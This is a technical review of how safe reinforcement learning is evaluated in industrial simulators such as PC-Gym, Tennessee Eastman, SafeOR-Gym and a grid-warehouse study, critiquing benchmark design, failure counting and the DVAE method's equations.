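Safety-Gymnasium resembles a warehouse vehicle more than a reactor, because the robot is penalized for a collision at the step when it happens, and braking usually removes the danger. For vehicles that carry loads, an evaluator might add tests like those in *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021). That simulator can repeatedly inject the same disturbance into the commands, the sensor readings or the robot's inertia. It also supplies the equations of motion, so a conventional model-based controller can take the same test. The warehouse simulator of Andersen and colleagues includes an expert system for comparison.

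### Single pieces of equipment

PC-Gym contains a stirred reactor, a five-stage extraction column, a crystallizer and a set of four connected water tanks. The reactor has two states, concentration and temperature, and one input, the temperature of the cooling water. Grouping the constants, its temperature T follows

dT/dt = a(T_f − T) + b·C·exp(−E/RT) + c(T_c − T)

where T_f is the temperature of the feed, C the concentration of the reactant, T_c the temperature of the cooling water, E the energy needed to start the reaction and R the gas constant. The middle term is the heat of reaction, which rises steeply with temperature, while the cooling term changes only in proportion to it. In some conditions, an extra degree therefore produces more heat than the cooling removes. A simulator with this term can reproduce the start of a runaway, which a robot simulator cannot.

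An experiment with this reactor shows that the choice of disturbances can change which algorithm looks better. Bloor and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), to hold the reactor at 340 K. Partway through each episode, the feed temperature jumped to a random value between 330 K and 370 K. Within this range, the average shortfall against the comparison controller was 77 for SAC and 139 for DDPG. When the feed jumped to 375 K, only 5 K beyond the training range, SAC's aggressive corrections caused a large temperature spike, and its shortfall rose to 525, while DDPG's rose to 408. An evaluator who tested only the training range would have picked SAC, even though it was the more dangerous policy just outside that range.

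The baseline is a model predictive controller (MPC) that knows the reactor's exact equations and all future disturbances. Its performance is the best achievable, and an MPC on a real plant would do worse.

PC-Gym handles constraints by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and also reports violations at every step. In a test with a temperature band of 321 K to 327 K, the penalty cut the reported violation probability from 0.0727 to 0.0003. The paper defines this probability as the share of episodes with a violation, but its plot of this test covers 50 episodes, so the smallest non-zero share would be 0.02. The two values are probably shares of steps instead, because they match 218 and 1 out of 3,000, the total number of steps in 50 episodes of 60 steps each. If so, the agent without the penalty may have left the band in every episode.

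Results on one piece of equipment are also weak evidence of how an algorithm will do on another. DDPG came closest to the comparison controller on the reactor, SAC on the extraction column and the tanks, and a third algorithm, PPO, on the crystallizer. But each algorithm was trained only once per process, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### The Tennessee Eastman process

Downs and Vogel published the Tennessee Eastman process in 1993 as a challenge for control engineers. The simulated plant makes two products (G and H) from four reactants (A, C, D and E), with F as a by-product. The reactions give off heat, and the plant is unstable without feedback control (*Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, 2020), so a policy that does nothing will fail.

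The reactor's output passes through a condenser to a separator. A compressor returns the vapour to the reactor, and the liquid goes on to a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the product. Because of this loop, a disturbance in one unit can travel through the others and return to it. *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes* (2021) points out that the plant does not measure every variable linking these units, so a controller has to work with incomplete information.

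A controller can adjust 12 variables, mostly valves. *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (2023) counts 41 measurements. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which uses the process to certify policies, counts 52, probably by including 11 of the adjustable variables. Its episodes last 960 three-minute steps, or 48 hours, and its 21 numbered disturbances include the loss of a feed, a change in cooling water temperature and a sticking valve.

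The original problem statement sets two levels of limits. In normal operation, the reactor should stay below 2,895 kPa and 150 °C. The plant shuts down if the reactor reaches 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the liquid in the reactor, separator or stripper gets far too high or too low. An evaluator can treat time above the normal limits as a recoverable violation and a shutdown as a terminal one. The shutdown rate measures how often the controller would need the protection system, not how often accidents would happen, because the simulator does not model what follows if that system fails.

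Simulators called "Tennessee Eastman" can be very different. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* uses a linear model with eight states, four inputs and ten outputs. A linear model can be unstable, but it cannot reproduce a reaction whose heat output rises exponentially with temperature. Readers should check which version produced a result, and whether the agent moved the valves directly or only chose targets for the existing control loops.

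### Delay and hidden states

The Industrial Benchmark is hard in ways that PC-Gym's reactor is not. The agent adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, each on a scale from 0 to 100. An outside variable p, which could stand for the load on a power plant, affects the results but is beyond the agent's control. The operating cost at step t is

θₜ = exp((2p + 4v + 2.5g)/100)

where v is velocity and g is gain. The agent does not see θₜ. It sees a noisy reading that includes a weighted average of the operating costs from five to nine steps earlier. Suppose it raises the gain from 0 to 50 in five steps, which is the fastest it can go. The operating cost is then about 3.5 times as high, but the reading has not yet begun to reflect the change. A controller that waits for the reading to rise before backing off would be far too late.

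Changing velocity and gain to lower the operating cost increases wear, which the benchmark calls fatigue. The reward is minus the consumption minus three times the fatigue. Because of how the shift setting affects other hidden states, the best policy never settles at a fixed point, so an agent has to use past observations to do well.

These features make the benchmark a good test of control under delay, but it has no safety constraint. The "safe zone" that Hein and colleagues describe is the set of shift values that avoid a growing penalty, and is unrelated to accidents. An evaluator who wants a safety result must add a constraint, such as a limit on fatigue. The task can also differ between papers. Gu, for example, has the agent bring velocity from a start value such as 50 to a target such as 70 while limiting energy use and wear.

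### Power networks

RL2Grid, which several grid operators helped design, builds on Grid2Op, a simulator from the French transmission operator RTE. Its 39 tasks use seven versions of three networks, which have 14, 36 and 118 substations. In 32 tasks, the agent switches lines or changes how equipment connects within a substation. In the other seven, it adjusts the output of generators and any batteries. Changing these connections costs almost nothing, but a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations.

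Some tasks include scheduled maintenance, which the agent can anticipate, and unpredictable line failures. A disconnected line must stay out for several steps. The grid collapses if it cannot meet the total demand or if part of it becomes disconnected. One bad switching decision can therefore lead to a collapse much later in the month, which short episodes would end too early to show.

Most grid limits apply at every step, but Marchesini and colleagues note that existing algorithms handle limits on a running total more easily. For comparison, they supply two simple rules based on operators' practice: reconnect lines when possible, and otherwise leave the grid alone when it is running normally. Adding these rules to the learning agents greatly improved the performance of every algorithm they tested.

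### Connected processes and changes of product

Two further benchmarks from 2025 cover situations that the simulators above mostly leave out. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* simulates a polymer reactor that switches between product grades. Operators supervise these changes closely and often step in by hand, so plants have rich records that an agent could learn from without experimenting. Because the reaction gives off heat, the grade change is a useful test of whether a policy trained on records stays safe away from steady operation.

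*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (2025) joins two different types of process in sequence. An evaluator can compare one agent that controls both with two agents that control one each, and can test whether a policy that works well on its own unit causes problems in the next one. The two agents learn in turn, with separate rewards, so the benchmark does not test what happens when both change at once.

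*DEPLOY-RL* adds a range of stress settings to its simulators. In a papermaking simulator, the evaluator can vary the noise, delay and gradual drift. On Tennessee Eastman, the paper combines the numbered disturbances with noise and sticking valves. This approach is easy to copy in other simulators, and it shows the conditions in which a policy fails instead of giving a single result.

### SafeOR-Gym

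Hazards in operations planning come more from bad plans than from poor moment-to-moment control. A bad plan might run a compressor past its maintenance date, overfill a tank or overload a power line. SafeOR-Gym has nine operations planning environments. The latest version of the paper tests eight safe learning algorithms on them, up from five in the first version.

For each environment, Ramanujam and colleagues used a conventional optimization solver to find the highest reward obtainable without breaking any constraint. They count an environment as solved to "reasonable optimality" if an algorithm gets within 35% of that reward with an average cost below 25 per episode. Five of the nine environments met the criterion.

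| Environment | Episode | What adds to the cost | Lowest average cost | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory across a supply chain | 30 days | Orders, stock or backlog out of bounds | 0 | Met |
| Compressor production and maintenance | 31 days | Late, early or interrupted maintenance, missed demand | 19.9 | Met |
| Switching generators on and off | 24 hours | Switching too soon, changing output too fast | 0 | Met |
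| Power grid with batteries | 24 hours | Equipment limits, power imbalance | 0.02 | Met |
| Building generators and lines | 10 periods | Too many generators in a region, unmet demand | 0 | Met |
| Blending liquids | 6 periods | Tank limits, filling and emptying at once, wrong quality | 180 | Not met |
| Batch production, fixed equipment (RTN) | 30 periods | Stock out of bounds, unavailable equipment | 71 | Not met |
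| Batch production, assigned equipment (STN) | 30 periods | Stock out of bounds, unavailable equipment | 71 | Not met |
| Air separation plant | 168 hours | Full storage, missed daily demand | 11,748 | Not met |

Each environment defines cost differently. In batch production, each stock level outside its bounds adds 1 to the cost at each step. In the generator task, the cost is a penalty factor times the sum of the number of switching violations and the amount by which changes in output exceeded their limit. In the task of planning new generators, exceeding a limit adds a fixed amount plus the square of the excess. A cost limit of 25 is therefore strict in some environments and loose in others. Missed demand lowers the reward in batch production but raises the cost at the air separation plant.

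A policy can meet the criterion with a reward well below the optimum. In the inventory task, the optimum is 11,266. OnCRPO, an algorithm that alternates between raising reward and reducing cost, earned 7,599 and qualified at 33% below the optimum. CPO earned 7,303 and just missed at 35.2% below. A simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold earned 10,949, more than any of the eight algorithms. A manager who already uses such a rule would therefore lose money by switching to one of these algorithms, even one that meets the criterion for solving the task.

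In the four unsolved environments, the difficulty seems to come from on/off decisions and conflicting constraints. A small change in an action can make a whole schedule infeasible. Two environments also showed problems that would not have appeared in a test with a single constraint. In the blending task, CPO and two similar methods quickly learned to keep the tanks within their limits, but they increasingly broke the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. The lowest-cost policy earned a reward of about zero and still had a cost of 180. At the air separation plant, some agents began to miss demand only after they had learned not to overfill the storage tanks.

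The paper's overall ranking needs care too. It scores each method as

S = αR − (1 − α)C

where R and C are reward and cost, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α runs from 0 to 1. The winner is the method that scores highest over the widest range of α. In the maintenance task, two methods tied for first place with an average cost of 11,461 each, because they spent very little on production. TRPOLag, which combines small policy updates with a Lagrange multiplier, had a cost of 19.9 and was the only method below 25. The formula treats safety as something to trade for reward, which makes it unsuitable for choosing a controller when the constraint is hard.

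SafeOR-Gym's main weakness as a plant simulator is that almost nothing unexpected happens in it. SafeOR-Gym evaluates agents over ten episodes, but with a fixed policy in a deterministic environment, the episodes are nearly identical. One variant of the maintenance task adds random failures by letting each compressor reach its limit up to two days early. CPO's average cost was 7.9 in this variant and 29.6 in the deterministic one. Random failures should not make the task safer, so the difference probably reflects variation between training runs.

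### When the simulator repairs an unsafe action

Simulators often change an impossible or unsafe action before carrying it out. This keeps the program running, but it can also remove the accident that the evaluator wants to count. In TwoRoom, for example, the disc slides along a wall. The Industrial Benchmark limits each setting to between 0 and 100, and an agent that keeps trying to move a setting past that range receives no penalty.

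SafeOR-Gym adds most costs before making the repair, so the attempt still appears in the results. But the repair prevents the physical consequences, as the compressor task shows. Suppose a compressor must have maintenance within 20 days of its last service, and the work takes three days. On day 20, the agent schedules no maintenance and asks the compressor to run at 90% of capacity. The environment then does the following:

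1. It adds a fixed penalty for overdue maintenance.
2. It calculates the penalty for missed demand from the output that the agent asked for, as though the compressor will run at 90%.
3. It overrides the action, starting maintenance and setting the compressor's output to zero.
4. It resets the days since maintenance to zero and records two more days of work.

If the agent selects the action to run the compressor again the next day, it receives a penalty for interrupting maintenance, and the environment overrides the action as before. After the third day of maintenance, the compressor is available as normal.

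The simulated compressor never breaks. The penalty in the cost formula grows with each overdue day, but the override keeps a compressor from becoming more than barely overdue unless it starts the episode that way. The demand penalty also ignores the output lost on day 20. A policy could learn to skip maintenance, accept the fixed penalty and rely on the override to schedule the work. In a plant without the same override, that policy would run the compressor until it failed.

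The order of the steps can hide an agent's attempt to use unavailable equipment. The batch environments calculate the penalty for using such equipment from the repaired action. If the equipment is completely unavailable, the environment has already set the batch size to zero, so the penalty is also zero. The attempt then appears only in a separate penalty for the size of the repair.

Other repairs soften the consequences of a bad plan. When a plan overloads a line in the multi-site generator task, the environment adds a cost but then treats the line as carrying its maximum. In the battery task, imaginary generators cover local power shortages, at a price. Neither simulator can produce the chain of line failures that turns an overload into a blackout.

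RL2Grid excludes some dangerous actions from its easier tasks. Its designers ranked switching actions by how long the grid survived after them, and these tasks offer only the highest-ranked ones. The smallest network has one level with 50 actions and another with 209. Good results with 50 actions partly reflect this selection, and an operator would need to impose the same restriction on the real grid.

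An evaluator can expose these effects by logging both the action the agent proposed and the action the simulator carried out, and by counting every safety-related override as a violation. The evaluator can then run the trained policy with the repairs switched off, which SafeOR-Gym's blending task allows through a setting. If the repairs cannot be switched off, the evaluator can end the episode at the first override and record a failure. If the plant has a protection system that makes the same corrections, the test should include it, but the evaluator should report how often it acted.

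## Counting failures while the agent learns: the grid-warehouse experiments

When Andersen and colleagues began their work, they knew of no published study that used reinforcement learning to drive the taxis in an automated warehouse. In 2019, they released a simulator and a learning method for the task and measured how many orders the taxis completed. In 2020, they released a revised simulator and a method with explicit safety features, and counted failures during training. The two studies cover most of the steps in a safety evaluation, but they also contain mistakes and gaps that another evaluator could easily repeat.

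### Deep Warehouse and the 2019 experiment

Deep Warehouse, the first simulator, divides the top of the storage block into a grid of cells, some of which are pickup or delivery points. The feedback to a taxi depends on how long its task takes. In the harder of two control modes, every action is a number between 0 and 1 instead of an on/off choice. The simulator can keep running while the controller selects an action, so a slow controller acts on outdated information about the warehouse.

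The main experiment put 20 taxis on a 30 × 30 grid, all running the same policy. Andersen and colleagues compared their method, DVAE-2, with two standard algorithms, a deep Q-network (DQN) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). DQN estimates the return of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. PPO adjusts the policy directly, in small steps. Both are model-free, meaning they learn from the environment's responses without building a model of it. DVAE-2 trained a PPO policy inside a learned model, with the same settings as the plain PPO agent, so any difference between DVAE-2 and plain PPO comes mostly from the learned model.

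Over 12 trials, DVAE-2 completed more orders than PPO or DQN and needed less data. In the strategy game Deep RTS, DVAE-2 learned from less data than PPO but ended with a lower score. In another game, Deep Line Wars, DQN did best.

The warehouse score counted completed orders and did not include collisions. On a grid with 20 taxis, a policy might complete more orders by passing closer to other taxis, and its score would rise even if it caused more collisions. Andersen and colleagues write that an agent completing 300 orders would beat many handcrafted warehouse algorithms, but they report no score for such an algorithm on the same grid.

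They based their case for safety on the method's design. The learner watches the warehouse without controlling a taxi, which, they write, "guarantees safety during training". A program that only watches cannot cause a crash, but the risk returns when the learned policy replaces the expert system, and the 2019 experiment did not measure that risk.

### ASRS-Lab

The 2020 simulator, ASRS-Lab, takes its name from "automated storage and retrieval system". Its layout and controls are nearly the same as Deep Warehouse's. It can also simulate warehouses with shuttles or aisles, but Andersen and colleagues used grids of 11 × 11, 21 × 21 and 41 × 41 cells.

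A taxi receives rewards for pickup and delivery and a penalty for entering a catastrophic state. Andersen and colleagues do not give the size of this penalty or the number of taxis on each grid, although both affect how often an agent crashes. For example, 20 taxis would fill about one cell in six on the smallest grid and one in 84 on the largest.

### How DVAE learns

The method in the 2020 study is the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder, or DVAE. It works in four steps:

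1. The expert system runs the warehouse as usual. DVAE records each state, the expert's action, the reward and the next state.
2. DVAE trains a predictive model on these records. An encoder compresses each state into a short list of numbers. A second network, which has a memory, reads a sequence of these lists and predicts what comes next. Two decoders turn the prediction into an image of the next state and a reward.
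3. A deep Q-network practises inside the model. It starts from a recorded state and chooses an action, and the model returns a predicted state and reward. The network updates its estimates and continues from the predicted state.
4. The agent moves to the target system, gradually, at a pace that depends on how often it enters catastrophic states. It can continue learning there.

On an empty grid with one vehicle, the compressed form needed only two numbers, the vehicle's row and column.

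Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can enter catastrophic states in the fourth step, once it acts directly on the target system. The rule for pacing the transition depends on such events, so the agent may have to crash before the rule can slow the transition.

It is also unclear whether the third step is fully offline. In the algorithm listing, each starting state comes from the expert's records, but another passage has the agent send the first action of each imagined sequence to the real environment. In the experiments, the agent practised for 2 million steps in sequences of 40, and Andersen and colleagues write that this required only 50,000 steps in the real environment, or one per sequence. Practice added no danger if the expert system chose those 50,000 actions, but if the untrained agent chose them, it had 50,000 chances to crash a taxi before training officially began.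 An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by logging which controller chose each action and counting failures from the agent's first action.

### The risk and utility equations

During exploration, DVAE gives each action a risk score:

R(s, a) = w·H(s, a) − (1 − w)·E[G] / maxₐ |E[G]|

Here H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices evenly over many actions. E[G] is the action's expected return, and dividing it by the largest absolute value among the available actions keeps it between −1 and 1. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms. An action with a low expected return therefore has a high risk.

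Equation 11 in the paper combines this risk with the probability π(a|s) that the policy already gives to the action:

U_risk(s, a) = α·R(s, a) + (1 − α)·π(a|s)

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, is meant to set how strongly the agent avoids risk. A further term measures how badly the model predicted the next state:

Cu = ½ ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

Other researchers use this quantity as a bonus, called curiosity, to draw an agent towards unfamiliar states. Andersen and colleagues want the opposite, because an agent in an unfamiliar state does not know what its actions will do. Equation 13 adds the term to the utility:

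U(s, a) = U_risk(s, a) + α·Cu

Both signs are wrong for the stated purpose, because the agent favours actions with high utility and the printed equations give more utility to riskier and less predictable actions.

Suppose a taxi can either wait for another taxi to pass or cut in front of it. The policy gives each action a probability of 0.5, so its entropy is 1 bit. The example uses α = 0.7 and w = 0.3.

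| Quantity | Wait | Cut in front |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 8 | −4 |
| Prediction error, Cu | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Risk, R | −0.40 | 0.65 |
| Utility as printed | −0.06 | 1.03 |
| Utility with minus signs before αR and αCu | 0.36 | −0.73 |

As printed, the equations favour cutting in front. With the two signs reversed, they favour waiting.

The most likely explanation is that the printed equations contain a mistake that the code did not. In the experiments, higher values of α went with fewer failures, whereas the printed equations should have produced more. Anyone who implements DVAE from the paper needs to change both signs, and anyone who reports a failure rate for such an implementation should state whether they used the printed or the corrected signs.

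Correcting the signs leaves three other difficulties. The first is that calculating Cu requires the actual next state, which the agent learns only after it has acted and which does not exist inside the learned model. To avoid an unpredictable action, the agent would have to estimate the error beforehand from similar past situations, and the equations do not include such an estimate.

The entropy term also cannot make one action look safer than another if H describes the policy as a whole, as the text says. H is then the same for every action in a given state, so the term raises or lowers all the risk scores together.

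Finally, DVAE's constrained decision process constrains only the model's prediction error. A taxi that drives into the edge of the grid exactly as the model predicted still satisfies the constraint. The agent has to learn to avoid predictable crashes from their low expected return, as an ordinary agent does.

### Treating unchosen actions as unsafe

The expert system takes one action at each step, so its records do not include the outcomes of the other actions. Andersen and colleagues assume that every action the expert did not choose is unsafe. If the expert later returns to the same state and chooses a different action, the label for that new action changes to safe. The labels do not affect the expert's own choices.

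This is defensible because the model was trained only on the expert's actions, so its predictions for other actions are guesses. Treating an unknown action as dangerous is a cautious default in a warehouse.

But the assumption is flawed, because an unknown action isn't necessarily dangerous. If a taxi has ten actions, two for speed and eight for direction, then at each recorded step one action is labeled safe and nine unsafe. Many of those nine would only have been slower, and one might have been better. An expert system made of if-else rules usually makes the same choice in the same state, so recording it for longer may never correct these labels. An agent that strictly obeyed them would copy the expert, even though the purpose of training it was to improve on the expert.

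The labels can also be wrong in a way that causes accidents. Suppose the expert never brakes hard in a clear aisle because it has no reason to. The labels then mark hard braking there as unsafe. An agent trained on them learns to avoid braking hard in that aisle, even if a container falls into it and hard braking is the only action that would help.

Exact repeats of a state will be rare because there are about 4 × 10⁴⁰ ways to place 20 identical taxis on a 30 × 30 grid, before counting their speeds and orders. A neural network has to generalize from similar states, so whether it classifies an action as safe depends on which states it has learned to represent as similar. An evaluator could test the labels in the simulator by sampling states, trying every action in each and counting how many "unsafe" actions lead to a collision. The 2020 study does not report such a test.

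### The failure counts

Andersen and colleagues count the negative rewards an agent receives in each training episode. They ran 100 trials of 1,000 episodes in each environment and averaged the results. The number of trials is a strength of the study, since the 2019 experiment had only 12 and many safety results are based on fewer.

They compared DQN and PPO with three settings of DVAE. In every setting α and w add up to 1, so the two parameters never vary separately. With the signs corrected, the settings give these weights to the parts of the utility that can differ between actions:

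| Setting | Expected return | Current policy | Prediction error (as a penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.99, w = 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| α = 0.7, w = 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| α = 0.5, w = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

DVAE had fewer failures than the model-free algorithms in most environments, and its failures fell consistently as α rose and w fell. At the most cautious setting, the agent also learned more slowly or got stuck with a mediocre policy. The table suggests this is because, at α = 0.99, the agent nearly always takes the action that already looks best and has a predictable result. It therefore explores very little, which reduces crashes but may keep it from finding a better route.

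The comparison does not show which part of DVAE prevented the failures. DVAE practised in its learned model beforehand, while DQN and PPO started with no experience. DVAE also avoided risk and unpredictable states. The head start alone could in principle account for the whole reduction in failures. The study does not include a run with α set to zero, which would have kept the practice but removed both kinds of avoidance, or a DQN agent that first learned from the expert's records without a predictive model.

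Andersen and colleagues also don't report the expert system's own failure rate, which is a more serious omission for a warehouse operator. They used expert systems to generate the training data in every environment, so they could have counted those failures in the same way. Suppose DQN crashes on 20% of trips while learning, DVAE on 5% and the expert system on 0.1%. DVAE would then crash a quarter as often as DQN, but 50 times as often as the expert system it would replace.

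The unit of the failure rate is also unclear. The text describes a count of negative rewards per episode, but the plots show a percentage. If an agent collides once in a 200-step episode, its failure rate for that episode is 0.5% when measured by steps and 100% when measured by episodes. Without the denominator, readers can compare the curves with each other but cannot convert them into a number of crashes.

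Whether a negative reward means a catastrophe depends on the environment. In standard Acrobot, one of the test environments, every step before the goal has a reward of −1, so an agent that is merely slow would appear to fail constantly. In standard CartPole, no step has a negative reward, even when the pole falls. Andersen and colleagues write that negative rewards mark catastrophic states and that other rewards are positive, so they presumably changed these environments, but they do not list the changes. The geometric rule that Deng and colleagues used in 2026 avoids this problem because it does not depend on the reward.

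In the reward comparison on Deep Line Wars, DVAE also diverged with α at 0.7 and at 0.5, meaning that learning became unstable. Andersen and colleagues stopped these runs early, before 1 million steps. They mention 100 trials but do not state how many diverged or how they handled those runs in the averages. If 90 completed runs failed in 2% of episodes and ten diverged runs failed in 50%, for example, leaving out the diverged runs would lower the average from 6.8% to 2%. On real equipment, the unstable runs would matter most. An evaluator should include every run in the average up to the point where it stopped, and report how many runs were stopped at each setting.

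DVAE earned rewards comparable to those of DQN and PPO in the five environments where Andersen and colleagues compared them, including the 41 × 41 warehouse. So the lower failure counts there probably did not come from taxis standing still. They also found that the method generally needed extensive tuning for each environment. That is itself a safety problem, because each tuning attempt on real equipment is another training run in which the agent can crash.

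### How prediction errors grow

An agent that practises in a learned model learns from the model's mistakes as well as from its correct predictions. The mistakes accumulate, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. Andersen and colleagues measured the cumulative error after up to 100 predicted steps in 14 environments. These are the results for the warehouse and for the worst case, a two-player version of Deep RTS:

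| Environment | 10 steps | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS-Lab 11 × 11 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 7.47 | 14.91 | 25.10 |
| ASRS-Lab 21 × 21 | 0.36 | 1.91 | 7.53 | 16.62 | 28.75 |
| ASRS-Lab 41 × 41 | 0.43 | 2.98 | 10.50 | 25.06 | 43.02 |
| Deep RTS 1v1 | 2.72 | 16.29 | 65.98 | 143.02 | 255.99 |

An error of 32 means that an area of 32 × 32 pixels in the predicted image is wrong.

The paper describes this growth as exponential, which would mean that the error rises by the same factor from 25 to 50 steps, from 50 to 75 and from 75 to 100. If the error instead grew with the square of the number of steps, the factors would be 4.00, 2.25 and 1.78.

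| | 25 to 50 steps | 50 to 75 | 75 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic growth | 4.00 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| ASRS-Lab 11 × 11 | 3.59 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Deep RTS 1v1 | 4.05 | 2.17 | 1.79 |

The error's growth is much closer to quadratic than exponential. The growth factors fall similarly in all 14 environments, and between 10 and 100 steps the error grows roughly as the number of steps raised to a power between 1.86 and 2.05. If the error in Deep RTS had kept growing by a factor of 4.05 every 25 steps, it would have reached about 1,080 at 100 steps instead of 256.

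This pattern would appear if the paper's "cumulative" error is a sum over all the predicted steps and the error at each step grows linearly with the number of steps predicted. The sum would then grow with the square of that number.

The difference affects how far ahead an agent can usefully practise. Doubling the horizon always multiplies the error by four under quadratic growth, but by a larger factor each time under exponential growth. The model is therefore more reliable over long horizons than the paper's description implies, at least up to 100 steps.

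The paper's text gives the Deep RTS error at 100 steps as 284, but its table gives 255.99, with no explanation for the difference. According to the text, every pixel in the predicted image is wrong at this point. The table's value is very close to 256, a common image width, and if the images were 256 pixels wide, an error of 284 would be impossible. With either error, the model is useless for practice at that horizon.

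With DVAE, the agent practised on imagined sequences of 40 steps rather than 100. Interpolating in the table gives an error of about 7 at 40 steps on the 41 × 41 grid, or roughly 50 wrong pixels, compared with about 1,850 wrong pixels at 100 steps. The shorter horizon is clearly the better choice, but because every sequence begins in a recorded state, the agent never practises situations that take more than 40 steps to reach from the expert's normal operation. Andersen and colleagues had found in 2019 that shorter sequences gave better policies, though they apparently required more real data.

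Pixel error is also a poor measure of safety. A few wrong pixels can move another taxi out of the agent's path in the predicted image, while fifty in an empty corner of the warehouse do no harm. The agent then drives through the false gap, receives a predicted reward and learns to do it again. A more useful test would report, at each prediction horizon, the share of real collisions that the model missed and the share of its predicted collisions that did not occur. The missed collisions matter more for safety because the agent learns from them that a dangerous action is harmless.

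### From the simulator to a warehouse

Andersen and colleagues call the system that the model imitates "the real environment", but in their experiments it was always a simulator or a game, and the agent never controlled a physical taxi. They found that an agent that had practised in a learned model usually had fewer failures than DQN or PPO when it moved to the simulator.

A physical warehouse would add a second gap. The first lies between the learned model and ASRS-Lab, and the second between ASRS-Lab and the warehouse. Both studies cite a bound from Janner and colleagues that describes the first kind of gap:

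return in the real environment ≥ return in the model − C

where C depends on how inaccurate the model is. If a policy earns 8 in the model and C is 3, it will earn at least 5 in reality. The bound concerns return, so it does not limit the number of crashes unless the return penalizes each one heavily enough. Neither warehouse study reports a value for C.

An evaluator can measure the first gap for collisions by running the same finished policy in the model and in the simulator. If it crashes on 0.5% of trips in the model and 3% in the simulator, the model understates the simulator's collision rate by a factor of six. Measuring the second gap requires data from the warehouse, and the expert system's records are a natural place to start. If the expert system has one near miss per thousand trips in the warehouse but one per hundred thousand in ASRS-Lab, the simulator produces too few near misses,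 and an agent's low failure rate there is weak evidence that it would be safe in the warehouse.

### Later work with learned models

In a companion conference paper, *Safer Reinforcement Learning for Agents in Industrial Grid-Warehousing*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2020) combine DVAE's constraint and risk-directed exploration with external knowledge from people. They report performance comparable to model-free algorithms with a substantially lower risk of entering catastrophic states. External knowledge could fill a gap in the expert's records. For example, an engineer could specify that two taxis cannot occupy the same cell, so the agent would not need to see a recorded crash to learn it.

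The warehouse research then became part of Andersen's doctoral dissertation, which the University of Agder announced in *Advances in Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2022). The dissertation presents four algorithms that use learned models, and two of these algorithms focus on safety during learning. It covers DVAE and a later method called ORACLE. The university describes the work as moving "towards solving" the problems of safety and data efficiency, which fits the evidence better than the 2019 paper's guarantee.

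Other researchers began to use learned models to check actions as well as to practise them. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a learned model to look ahead and check whether the actions a policy is about to take are safe. Earlier shields of this kind needed either a simplified description of the hazards or a highly accurate simulator. A learned model removes that requirement, but the prediction errors that DVAE's agent would learn from become errors in the safety check.

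*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model that explicitly predicts safety violations as well as the environment's behaviour. It also trains two policies, one to maximize reward and one to stay safe. The agent normally follows the first but switches to the second when the model predicts a violation. In DVAE, by contrast, a predicted crash only lowers an action's expected return, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

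Oseni and colleagues report nearly zero safety violations and better results than model-free methods. This would carry over to a warehouse only if the warning comes early enough for the safe policy to act and the model has examples of violations to learn from. A taxi that needs ten steps to stop, for example, needs a model that reliably predicts collisions at least ten steps ahead. If the examples come from the agent's own mistakes, a count of violations that begins after the model has become accurate will miss the most dangerous part of training. Training on expert records, as DVAE does, avoids those early crashes, but the records contain few violations. Deliberate crashes in a simulator could supply more, if simulated taxis crash the way real ones do.

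## Comparing constrained methods with each other and with existing controllers

Andersen and colleagues compared DVAE with DQN and PPO, neither of which has a safety constraint. Outperforming them does not show that DVAE is safer than a method designed to keep cost under a limit, or that any learned policy should replace the expert system. An evaluator needs to compare DVAE with both constrained methods and the expert system.

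### How each method trades reward against cost

Lagrangian methods charge the agent for cost at a price set by the multiplier λ. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, describe them as the usual approach to a CMDP. The algorithm improves the policy with λ held fixed, measures the average episode cost Ĉ, and then updates the multiplier:

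λ_new = max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)/T)

Here T is the number of steps in an episode and η is a learning rate. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a large comparison of safe methods, set η to 3 and d to 25 and start λ at 0. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and the first policy has an average cost of 100, roughly what an unconstrained agent incurs in one of their navigation tasks. Then

λ_new = 0 + 3 × (100 − 25)/1,000 = 0.225

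Each unit of cost now takes 0.225 off the agent's reward. A shortcut that earns 1 extra point of reward and incurs 4 units of cost still gains the agent 0.1. If the next policy has an average cost of 80, λ rises to 0.39. The shortcut's penalty is then 1.56, more than the point it earns, so the agent stops using it.

If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls by only 0.03 per update, so the shortcut takes five updates to become worthwhile again. Until then the agent is more cautious than the limit requires, and afterwards it may exceed the limit again.

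This update is the integral part of a PID controller, because λ accumulates past excesses over the cost limit. PPO-PID adds the proportional and derivative parts. With the gains in CRAX, the proportional term is 0.75 at a cost of 100 and −0.10 at a cost of 15, so the penalty disappears almost as soon as the cost falls below the limit.

Penalty methods set the weight on cost more directly. PPO-Cost subtracts one point of reward per unit of cost, so the shortcut is a net loss of 3 whatever the limit is. P3O starts with a penalty coefficient of 0.01. At each update, it raises the coefficient by 10% if the cost is over the limit and lowers it by 10% otherwise. The coefficient needs 25 consecutive increases to grow tenfold, so P3O is nearly unconstrained at first.

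A trust-region method limits how far the policy can move in one update. CPO solves

maximize g·Δ subject to Ĉ + b·Δ ≤ d and D(π_old, π_new) ≤ δ

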